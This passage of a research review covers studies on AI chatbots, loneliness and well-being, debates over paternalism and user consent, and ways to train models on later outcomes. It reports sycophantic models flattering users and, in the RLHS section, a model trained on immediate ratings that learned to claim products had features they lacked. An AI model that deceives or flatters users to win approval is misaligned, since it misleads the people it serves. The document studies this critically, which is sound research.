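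A later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues helps to show what caused the relief. They had 1,381 people talk for a quarter of an hour to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a capable but unemotional assistant by 2.1. A bot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar had no clear effect, so typing to a machine was not enough by itself. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this feeling statistically accounted for more of the relief than how well the chatbot performed.

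The researchers also tested whether the relief would wear off with repetition. For a week, one group talked to a companion for fifteen minutes a day, while another only reported how lonely they were. Over the week, the first group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, and the drops were similar in size from the second day on. This is good evidence against rapid adaptation, at least within a week.

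But judging by the same figures, each day's relief seems to have mostly faded by the next. If each 5.9-point drop had lasted, loneliness would have fallen from 36.6 to zero within seven days. Instead, it fell slowly in both groups, including the one that didn't use the chatbot. The companion made people feel better for a quarter of an hour each day, and perhaps for the evening, but these figures don't show that it left them less lonely by the following afternoon.

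The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study there that looked for longer-lasting change. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which would favour the human partner. But another student can become a friend with friends of her own, which is part of the value of human company.

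### People who keep using chatbots

Companies mainly know that their users chose to come back, and several studies have looked at how such people fare. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people for four weeks, covering more than 300,000 messages. Participants were randomly assigned to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the revised analysis, none of these conditions made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever condition they were in.

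This pattern has at least two explanations. Heavy use could make people lonelier, or lonely people could have more free time to spend with a chatbot. The trial randomised which kind of chatbot people used but let them choose how much to use it, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The same difficulty affects research on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users and read chat histories from 237 of them for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Only 12 per cent said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". A company that asked users their main reason for using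 it would therefore miss much of the companionship it was providing.

People who used the chatbot mainly for companionship had lower well-being, by roughly half a standard deviation, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. But across all purposes, people who used it more intensively had higher well-being on average. So what people use a chatbot for seems to matter more than how much they use it.

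People with few close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which fits the idea that they were looking for company they lacked. If chatbots provided it, one would expect a small social circle to go with less unhappiness among people who used them for companionship than among other users. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Their result is only weak evidence against the idea that AI companions make up for missing friends, because the survey took place at a single point in time and the loneliest users might have been even worse off without a chatbot.

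Following people over time helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. 404 Media describes a 2026 study in *Psychological Science* by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,149 adults every few months for a year. They report that lonelier people later turned to chatbots for company more, and that people who turned to chatbots for company more were later lonelier. If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use chatbots, so something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, could have increased both for months.

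*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Character.AI, surveyed 1,182 users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more at the follow-up. Initial use did not directly predict later well-being, but people who were still heavily engaged at the follow-up had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

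The researchers propose that the chatbots had displaced human company. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and one standard deviation more time in person was associated with 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations higher well-being. The researchers estimated a very small indirect effect on well-being of −0.02 standard deviations. They measured use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness could have led people to stay at home with a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer that survey. The results could be too negative if people who had stopped using chatbots because they felt better were less likely to answer, or too mild if those who had stopped because they felt much worse were less likely to.

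### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by taking AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

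Unlike Character.AI users, these people mostly wanted practical help. Work or other productive tasks were the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. One might expect that losing such a tool would leave them with less time and not improve their social lives.

Participants who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). They did not clearly spend more time socialising on average, but the gap between the groups widened over time. They did not spend noticeably more or less time working.

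Participants' answers to an open question suggest how this happened. About 8 per cent said that they had asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working out ideas with colleagues. Even practical requests like these get people talking to each other. Others said that they had sought out company more, or had been less distracted when they had it. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but not for those who used ChatGPT more each day. Zhao and colleagues think that an assistant may gradually become part of someone's routine, and that this matters more than how long they use it each day.

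Two weeks after the experiment ended, the group that had gone without AI was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more autonomous, two of the basic psychological needs, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been clear at the end of the two-week experiment. Mood and general well-being did not differ between the groups at either point, so a company that asked only how cheerful people felt would have missed these gains.

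The effects are small, and the experiment has some weaknesses. In the fourteen-day group, 86 per cent of people completed the final survey, against 74 per cent in the one-day group, and only 442 people answered the follow-up survey two weeks later. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for the uneven losses. People also knew which group they were in. Those paid $80 to give up ChatGPT may have paid more attention to pleasant conversations and attributed them to giving it up, though one might then expect them to report a better mood as well. In the fourteen-day group, 42 per cent said that their social lives had changed little or not at all, and 9 per cent described worse or mixed changes.

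An experiment that got people to talk to a chatbot, rather than give one up, seems to have had a similar result. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. They felt better about the conversations but may have ended up lonelier. If so, the harm is not limited to Americans willing to give up ChatGPT for money.

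### Why the results differ

De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness, while Zhao and colleagues found that going without AI reduces it. Both findings can be right because the studies compared different things over different periods.

| Study | Comparison | When measured | Loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot against doing nothing, YouTube or a stranger | Straight after 15 minutes | Lower with a chatbot, about as low as with a stranger |
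| UBC | Chatbot against a fellow student or a journal | After two weeks | Lower only with a fellow student |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot against cold chatbot | After four weeks | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice against text, personal against other topics | After four weeks | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days without AI against one | During two weeks, and two weeks later | Lower without AI |

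The studies that found relief measured it within minutes. Those that measured outcomes after weeks found no benefit from a warmer chatbot or a supportive AI friend, and some found that having AI at all left people slightly worse off. Adaptation explains part of this difference, since the mood gain from warm models shrank over the month. It can't explain all of it, because the companion in the week-long experiment reduced people's loneliness as much on the seventh day as on the second.

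What people would otherwise have done matters at least as much. Suppose that a chat lowers the woman's loneliness by 6 points for two hours and has no effect after that, which averages 0.75 points over her sixteen waking hours. A phone call to her sister would lower it by 1 point all day. Straight afterwards, the chat would look far better, by 6 points to 1, but the call would help more over the whole day. If she would otherwise have spent the evening alone in front of the television, the chat is a clear gain.

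On these invented figures, chatting every night makes her lonelier overall only if it replaces a call to her sister on more than three nights out of four. Chatting therefore has to replace human contact often for the harm to outweigh the relief, unless a call does much more good than the figures assume. It may well do so, because her sister can visit, remember what happened last spring and need help herself one day, so a missed call may mean losing more than the evening's comfort.

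Displacement also helps explain why making a chatbot warmer or colder had so little effect on people's social health. If talking to an AI system does harm mainly by reducing how much people talk to each other, a cold model may do about as much harm as a warm one. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot is also unlikely to displace much. In the three-week sycophancy trial, too, the groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

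Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in who was studied. The surveys of Character.AI users include many people who came to it because they lacked company, so their low well-being is part of the reason they use it. The experiments that assigned chatbots to people avoided this problem, but they recruited many people who would never have sought out an AI companion and who may benefit less from one than those who would.

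All these effects are modest. For most adults, a few weeks of talking to a friendly chatbot probably does little lasting good or harm, and the evidence does not justify telling a lonely person to stop. Displacement is the best explanation so far for why the relief doesn't accumulate, but the evidence for it is mainly one experiment with 625 people and surveys that cannot establish causation.

### Vulnerable users and longer periods

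Small average effects are weak evidence about the people most at risk. Suppose warm models made one person in a hundred worse off by two standard deviations, a very serious decline, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range that Kirk and colleagues could not rule out. About 800 people in their trial used warm models, so about eight would have been badly affected, and nobody could have reliably identified them from the questionnaires.

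Such people may not have been in the trials at all. Everyone who gave up ChatGPT in Zhao and colleagues' trial had first agreed to do so for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who felt unable to live without it. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population under careful monitoring, with a button for reporting harm in every conversation. They cite reports of mental health crises among users and lawsuits after the deaths of young people as signs that some users face dangers their trial could not detect. A lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death, but it would be unreasonable to wait for an experiment to settle the question, since no ethics committee would approve one that put suicidal people at risk.

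The experiments described here recruited adults and university students, but many younger people use AI companions too. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used one. Of the 1,060 teenagers questioned, 12 per cent had done so for emotional or mental health support, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. A fourteen-year-old is still learning how to make friends and how to fall out with them, so replacing time with people with time with a chatbot could harm her more than it would a man of forty. It could also harm her less, if the chatbot helps her through a year in which nobody at school will talk to her, but there is no good evidence either way.

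Vulnerable people might also gain the most. A housebound widower whose friends have died has little human contact for an AI companion to displace, and six points of relief every evening could be the best part of his day. De Freitas and colleagues note that a companion costs little and can reach people in remote places, where volunteer programmes struggle. None of the longer experiments analysed people like him separately, so their average results are a poor guide to whether he should have a companion.

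No one knows how companion chatbots affect people after several years. The longest of these studies was observational and followed people for about twelve months. The longest experiments lasted four weeks, or a little more with the follow-up. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for three years may have grown so used to it that it hardly affects her either way. She may also have let friendships lapse, and two weeks without the chatbot would not bring them back.

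## When a system aims at growth: lost comfort, paternalism and consent

The housebound widower might not want his companion replaced with a life coach. A system that aims at growth can also fail people by asking hard questions of someone who can barely cope, or by turning every request into a lesson.

Suppose the woman with the silent partner writes to the chatbot at one in the morning because she can't stop shaking. A system aimed at growth asks her what she is avoiding. That might be a good question at lunchtime, but at this hour she can't ring her partner or think clearly, and she loses the sleep she needs to talk to him well tomorrow. She also may not be avoiding anything. If her partner is only exhausted from work, the system has spoiled her night and may have started a quarrel over nothing. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who discussed a personal matter felt slightly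 worse at first than those who discussed hobbies, and were no better off later.

Pushing people can also backfire. Anderson and colleagues, who want language models to challenge users more, warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance and lower engagement. Reactance is the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to reassert a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A woman who reads every night that she ought to talk to her partner may become more determined not to, or switch to a chatbot that doesn't keep repeating the advice.

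Losing users matters even to a developer who doesn't care about revenue. Suppose a stern AI coach raises well-being by 4 points among people who keep using it, but half of its users leave in the first week. A gentler coach raises well-being by 3 points and keeps 90% of its users. If people who leave gain nothing, the average gain among everyone who started is 2 points with the stern coach and 2.7 with the gentler one. A company that surveyed only its remaining users would see gains of 4 and 3 points and wrongly choose the stern coach.

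In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of people who used generative AI chatbots for their mental health, several participants had also tried older apps that led them through fixed exercises, and found these less satisfying. One complained that such an app gave no sense of connection. People who liked chatbots were likely to say this, but the complaint still matters because exercises can only help people who keep using the app.

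### When relief should come first

Some distress has to ease before a person can do anything else. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* quotes the researcher Shoshani, who points out that anxiety tends to build in real time, often late at night or just before a difficult conversation, when no therapist is available. In the trial the article describes, people who used a conversational AI programme gained more in general well-being and life satisfaction than two comparison groups, and the gains were still present three months later. Quick relief can therefore come with lasting benefit, although the programme did not reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

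If a man is thinking of killing himself, the system should help to keep him safe and put him in touch with someone who can reach him, because he can't flourish in any sense if he dies. A reply can be warm and still dispute his belief that his family would be better off without him.

Grief is different because there may be nothing to fix. A man whose wife died last month may need years to recover. A system that asked what the loss had taught him would be treating her death as something he ought to learn from. He may find some meaning in it one day, but that is for him to decide, and until then he may want only to talk about her.

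A terminally ill person may not live long enough to benefit from an activity that takes effort at first. Suppose that learning to paint would lower a woman's well-being by 1 point a day for thirty days and then raise it by half a point a day. She would need ninety days to break even, so if she has six weeks to live, it would be a loss. Doctors reason similarly when they stop prescribing a drug whose benefits would take years to appear. But this reasoning applies only to activities valued for what they lead to. She may want to make peace with her brother, which an Aristotelian would count as living well now, however little time is left. Putting relief first means not pressing such projects on her, but it doesn't mean assuming that she wants only to be soothed, or lying to her about her prognosis.

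Plain entertainment needs no defence under any of the main theories of well-being. Someone who asks for a silly murder mystery to pass a train journey isn't avoiding anything, and a moral at the end would spoil the story. Even Aristotle, who thought amusement too trivial to be the point of life, approved of it as rest that prepares people for serious activity.

Relief is easiest to justify when the person cannot act yet, has nothing to put right or isn't putting anything off. On her first sleepless night, comfort has almost no downside for the woman, but by the ninetieth it may have become her way of postponing the conversation. Her messages on those two nights might be identical, so a system could tell the situations apart only if it remembered the nights in between.

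### What users lost with GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. According to the launch announcement, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction. Many users protested online. Some found the new model cold, some wrote about GPT-4o as a friend they had lost, and others complained that the change had disrupted their work routines.

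The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people. The model was back within days. Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that it had found no rise in sycophancy in its tests. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

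People lost something they valued. Altman said in an interview that August that some users had asked for ChatGPT's flattering manner back because nobody had ever encouraged them before. These users may lose their only source of encouragement when the model becomes more neutral, and telling them the change is good for them does little to make up for that.

Still, the protest doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people grew sadder about losing a model while feeling less understood by it. GPT-5 also wasn't built to promote growth. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose which version answered each question made GPT-5 look worse than it was, so some complaints were about quality. Others were about OpenAI removing a choice overnight. The protesters were a small minority, but the figure of 0.1 per cent probably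 understates how many people cared, since by then only paying users could pick GPT-4o. Even 0.1 per cent of several hundred million users could be several hundred thousand people.

Users complained that ChatGPT affirmed them too much, then complained that it had turned cold. Anderson and colleagues attribute both complaints to giving everyone the same compliant assistant, whatever kind of help each person wants.

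During the protest, Altman wrote that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them away from their longer-term well-being "(however they define it)". The hardest problem for a system that aims at growth is who defines that well-being.

### Whose idea of flourishing

A company that trains a system to promote growth has to decide what growth is. Suppose a woman has turned down a promotion to look after her father, and she thinks caring for him is the best thing she has ever done. A system that favours achievement and independence might suggest that she set some boundaries. If the company's staff built their own outlook into the system, it will give the same advice to everyone in her position, including people whose religion or upbringing taught them something else. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system oversteps if it has hidden values, pushes users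 towards a narrow set of values and justifies this as kindness.

Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He argued that people care most about their own lives and know their own circumstances best, while outsiders rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. This concern about outsiders applies strongly to a chatbot, which has only what the woman has typed to go on.

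Mill also thought that people develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. A hedonist can disregard this if the choices go badly enough, but a eudaimonic theorist can't, because autonomy and good judgement are among the things she wants the system to promote.

But Mill's principle is about compulsion, and a chatbot doesn't compel someone by disagreeing with them. Mill allowed other people to reason with a person, plead with him and even press unwanted advice on him, provided he remained the final judge. A system stays within those limits if it openly tells the woman that she seems to be putting off a conversation. It would exceed them if it quietly made its reassurance less satisfying so that she would tire of asking, because she wouldn't know the reason for the change and couldn't judge it for herself.

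Mill made one exception that bears on crises. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let a bystander seize him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, and most conversations with a chatbot leave time for a warning.

### Which self speaks for her

Even if the system lets the woman judge for herself, it still has to choose whether to prioritize the plan she makes on Sunday, what she asks for on Tuesday night or what she thinks when she looks back in spring.

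In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend steering people towards some options, while leaving them free to choose others, if this makes them better off "as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is a cafeteria, where somebody has to put the food in some order and the order affects what people take. A developer is in the same position, because a system has to answer the woman somehow before she has set any preference. Their standard of people's own judgment also meets part of Mill's objection, since it appeals to her idea of a good life and not to the company's.

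Thaler and Sunstein's standard works well if her judgement stays the same whatever the system does, but months of conversation may change it. Suppose she would give the following ratings out of 10.

| | Rating of a soothing system | Rating of a coaching system |
|---|---|---|
| After six months with the soothing system | 8 | 4 |
| After six months with the coaching system | 4 | 8 |

On these invented figures, she will think she got the better system whichever one the company gives her. Sunstein accepted in a 2018 paper that the standard may not identify a single best choice when people's later preferences depend on the nudge.

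Some evidence suggests that AI systems do change preferences in this way. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned personal topics to some people and non-personal topics to others, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the trial, they asked people whether they would choose to talk to an AI system or a human in various situations. They concluded that emotional support from AI shifted preferences even among people who hadn't chosen it. The three-week sycophancy trial and the trial of warm chatbots also left people more inclined to turn to AI.

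Good teachers change what their pupils want, and the pupils are often right to be grateful, so a changed preference isn't necessarily a worse one. To test whether a user's approval is good evidence that she is better off, a company could ask her on a calm afternoon what she wants from the system, then check months later whether she still agrees. It could also let her try both systems for a month each, in random order, which would come close to Mill's test of asking people who know both pleasures. If users mostly preferred whichever system they had used last, their ratings would reflect habit. The company could ask again after she had spent a few weeks without either system, or after explaining how the system had tried to influence her. If she stopped approving once she heard the explanation, her earlier approval would be poor evidence that she was better off.

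These checks would catch obvious cases, such as a user who praises her nightly chats but is relieved when the service goes down for a week. They would all miss a change of outlook so thorough that she endorsed it whichever way she considered it.

### Concierge, collaborator and coach

In a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson and colleagues propose that each provider offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to switch it on and would also choose a role for the system. The replies in the table are invented.

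| Role | What the system does | How it might answer "Does he still love me?" |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | Says that it can't know, then gives the most hopeful explanation that fits |
| Collaborator | Thinks the problem through with her | Lists what she has noticed and asks which explanations fit |
| Coach | Challenges her when it matters | Points out that she has asked on eleven nights running and asks what stops her asking him |

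When the system pushed back, it would briefly say why, referring to the evidence or to goals the user has stated. She could overrule it or change its role at any time. It would start with a gentle prompt, and challenge her more directly or suggest outside help only when more was at stake. It would also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated reassurance-seeking, one of those Anderson and colleagues list. It could then slow the conversation down, mention the pattern and ask whether she would like a different kind of help, rather than refuse to answer. Anderson and colleagues insist that a coach should behave differently over a whole conversation and not merely sound different, so choosing a coach would involve more than choosing between a friendly and a businesslike tone.

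They compare the system to a therapist who questions a client's story, a mentor who criticises an idea and a parent who refuses a child sweets, to show that people value such challenges. The parent is a bad model for dealing with adults. The mentor is a better one, but people usually choose a mentor whose judgement they have already seen, and the mentor gets to know them over years. A chatbot would have to earn trust some other way.

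Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that training on immediate preferences remains the best default, because most people want an agreeable assistant and would find it intrusive if the assistant tried to reform them. They reply that they would keep the default and add a separate mode. This protects people who only want help with a spreadsheet, but everyone who never opens the settings would still be using the system that Anderson and colleagues criticise.

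Another objection is that measuring long-term outcomes would be unreliable and invite surveillance. Proponents agree that it is difficult and want users to volunteer a small amount of information under strong privacy protection, though people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Proponents also point out, fairly, that companies already train on engagement and similar proxies, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking.

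Critics might also say that companies could do all this through menus and settings, without retraining the model. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this would keep working, because a model trained to win approval would still tend to act against instructions added later.

They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and can leave. They admit that some paternalism remains, since defaults, labels and menu design still steer people, and they want companies to audit those too. Their own labels illustrate the problem, since "coach" sounds like an ambitious person's choice and "concierge" sounds like a servant.

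Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would give users more control. They describe flourishing as "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what their systems should aim at. They contrast "consented guidance", where someone authorises a system to help her act on her own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. A user could also choose a system that simply followed her instructions. They compare the user to the client of a good lawyer or doctor, who relies on the expert's knowledge but makes the final decision.

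Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) would have a superintelligent system work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Laukkonen and colleagues avoid a difficulty in this older proposal by not assuming that wiser, better-informed people would all reach the same answer.

But they don't think all preferences deserve equal weight. They cite arguments that the standards attached to a role may sometimes override what a person prefers, which is hard to reconcile with letting users define flourishing for themselves. If a user writes that her idea of flourishing is never to hear a doubt about her business plan, someone has to decide whether the system should honour it. They leave open how users can meaningfully consent, which affects how much the proposal can achieve.

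### How far consent solves the problem

If the woman switches on a coach after reading that it may leave her feeling worse on some evenings, a challenge the next week carries out her wishes. Her consent may also affect whether the help works. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it. People who choose support may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that choosing caused the benefit. But a company would be unwise to assume that a mode that helped volunteers would help everyone it was forced on.

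Most people will probably never choose a mode and will stay with the default. In a 2001 study of a large American employer, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that fewer than half of comparable staff joined the retirement savings plan when they had to sign up, while 86 per cent took part when the company enrolled them automatically. Both groups were free to join or stay out. Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's users switch on a coaching mode and gain 2 points of well-being each, which raises the average across all users by 0.1 points. A change to the default that gave everyone else 0.2 points would raise the average by almost twice as much. A company that offers the mode therefore still has to justify its default.

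People given a choice may choose comfort. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic model. Some people would probably still prefer an agreeable system if they chose in advance and knew what each role was for, and a company would need a better reason to overrule them than disagreeing with their choice.

The woman can turn the coach off at one in the morning, when she is least likely to follow Sunday's plan. But if she couldn't turn it off, it might keep challenging her on a night when she was in real trouble. A reasonable compromise would be to give her comfort whenever she asked for it and have the coach return the next day unless she cancelled it then. That would respect her plan while allowing exceptions, and if she made many exceptions in a row, it would be worth asking her about them.

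Her consent also doesn't cover her partner. Advice to confront or leave him affects his life too, and he hasn't chosen any role for the system.

If a user has set no preference, the system could often just ask whether they want comfort or help deciding what to do, as friends often do. Asking before every reply would be tiresome, and asking in an emergency would be wrong, but asking once at the start of a hard conversation would be little trouble. It would also assume less about the user than automatically soothing or coaching them.

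### When happiness and meaning rise together

A system does not always have to choose between comfort and growth. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, by Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, reports a trial at Stanford University with 2,922 people. They tested four chatbots that each led people through a conversation based on earlier psychological research. One had people savour a good experience in detail, and another helped them express gratitude to a friend or relative. A third asked what gave their lives meaning. The last helped them retell their life as a "hero's journey", a story in which the main character meets challenges and grows.

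The comparison group also talked to a chatbot, and Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026) describe it as a neutral control in a conference abstract of the same title. This design is stronger than comparing a chatbot with no chatbot, because the novelty of talking to a machine can't explain the difference. All four structured chatbots improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning in life, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood. Hedonic and eudaimonic measures therefore rose together, including in people who were anxious or depressed at the start.

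One of the researchers explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI tools actually help us feel better* that the gains appeared after a single conversation. The team claims only short-term increases, and its abstracts give neither effect sizes nor follow-up results. If the five groups were equal, each had about 580 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, so the improvements could be statistically clear but small. The gain in meaning is also only a gain in how much meaning people felt.

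People who had used the structured chatbots were more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had previously been unwilling. This doesn't show that they booked appointments, but it is the opposite of the effect that worries critics of AI companions. Schöne and colleagues caution that their results don't apply to AI-based emotional support in general.

A longer trial suggests that such gains may last for weeks. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to use an app called Flourish or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel, chats with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as taking a walk or paying someone a compliment. Students with the app had more positive mood than those on the waiting list after four weeks (d = 0.23) and after six (d = 0.33). They also felt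 calmer, and their loneliness fell faster. Their flourishing scores held steady while the waiting group's fell slightly, so the app seems to have prevented a small decline more than it produced growth. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't clearly change.

This evidence needs some caution because two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it. The students on the waiting list were given no other activity, so attention or the expectation of benefit could explain part of the difference. Most of the differences over time were also only just statistically significant, with p-values between .01 and .05 across a long list of outcomes.

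The exercises in both trials were also pleasant to do. Thanking a friend, for example, feels good and helps the friendship. Neither trial had a chatbot tell people something they didn't want to hear. The trials show that a designer can often find an activity that serves both comfort and growth, but gratitude exercises may not help the woman find out why her partner has gone quiet.

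## Training a system on later outcomes

Designers can write exercises that are both pleasant and good for people, but they can't write one for every problem people bring to a chatbot. To get a model to choose well in other conversations, a company has to train it on some sign of how people fare later. Anderson and colleagues describe several such signs, which range from one that needs only a single reply to one that takes months of follow-up.

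### Markers within a reply

A company can score replies for features that psychologists connect with well-being. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply helps the user live with an uncertainty instead of settling it too early, invites the user to take another person's perspective, and separates emotional support from endorsement. For example, if a woman is worried about her partner's silence, "You sound worn out, and I can't tell from here what his silence means" comforts her without endorsing any view of him, while "You're right, he's just tired" comforts her by agreeing with her explanation.

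The company needs only a set of replies and a written description of each marker. A person or a second model scores each reply, and the company adds the scores to the reward. Each score applies to one reply, so this method avoids the credit-assignment problem.

A high score on such a marker may not predict any benefit. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers still have to validate these markers against outcomes that matter. People who readily take other perspectives may have better emotional well-being, but this doesn't show that a chatbot improves users' lives by inviting them to do so. A model can also learn to produce the marker in conversations where it does harm. For example, a model rewarded for asking "How might he see it?" may ask that of a woman whose partner hits her.

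### Ratings given in hindsight

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. When a shopper says that a chatbot was helpful, she is guessing that the television it recommended will suit her, and the chatbot has influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a system for making people too optimistic. They propose asking for the rating after the person knows how things turned out.

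Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones is slow and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. A language model plays the user, talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A "world model", which is also a language model, then generates the consequences. An evaluator sees these consequences before choosing the better of two conversations, and the choices become the data for ordinary preference training.

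They tested this on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

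The researchers also scored satisfaction from −1 to 1. After one kind of training on immediate ratings, a small open model averaged 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for the value of the purchase. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. After training on simulated hindsight, it averaged 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for value. Value was nearly as high, at 0.12, when the small model itself generated the consequences. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her.

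They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots. The study is good evidence that hindsight helps when an outcome is easy to check, but the participants were buying imaginary products to meet someone else's requirements, and they learned the outcome within minutes.

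The method is harder to apply to the woman, because the world model has to estimate what her partner is going through. Suppose that reassurance is worth +2 to her if he is only tired and −6 if he is leaving, while helping her ask him is worth +1 if he is tired and +3 if he is leaving. If the probability that he is leaving is p, reassurance is worth 2 − 8p on average and helping her ask is worth 1 + 2p. Reassurance therefore scores higher whenever the world model's estimate of p is below 10 per cent. A world model that slightly underestimated how often partners leave would train the chatbot to reassure everyone.

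The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that if each period's reward can vary by at most R, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N periods changes the comparison between two ways of behaving by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 per week and R = 1, the limit is 9 if the simulation stops in the first week and about 2.5 if it covers twelve more weeks. The guarantee depends on discounting the future. For a hedonist who counts every week equally, γ is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

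### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Companies can also ask real people how they are, but may not want to wait a year for each answer. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine early signals into an estimate of a treatment's later effect. The method needs data from an experiment that assigned people to different treatments and recorded only early signals, such as mood after two weeks. It also needs data on people whose early signals and later outcomes are both known, even if their treatments are not.

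The researcher uses the second set to predict the later outcome, Y, from the early signals, S, and background facts such as age, X. This prediction is the surrogate index:

index = E[Y | S, X]

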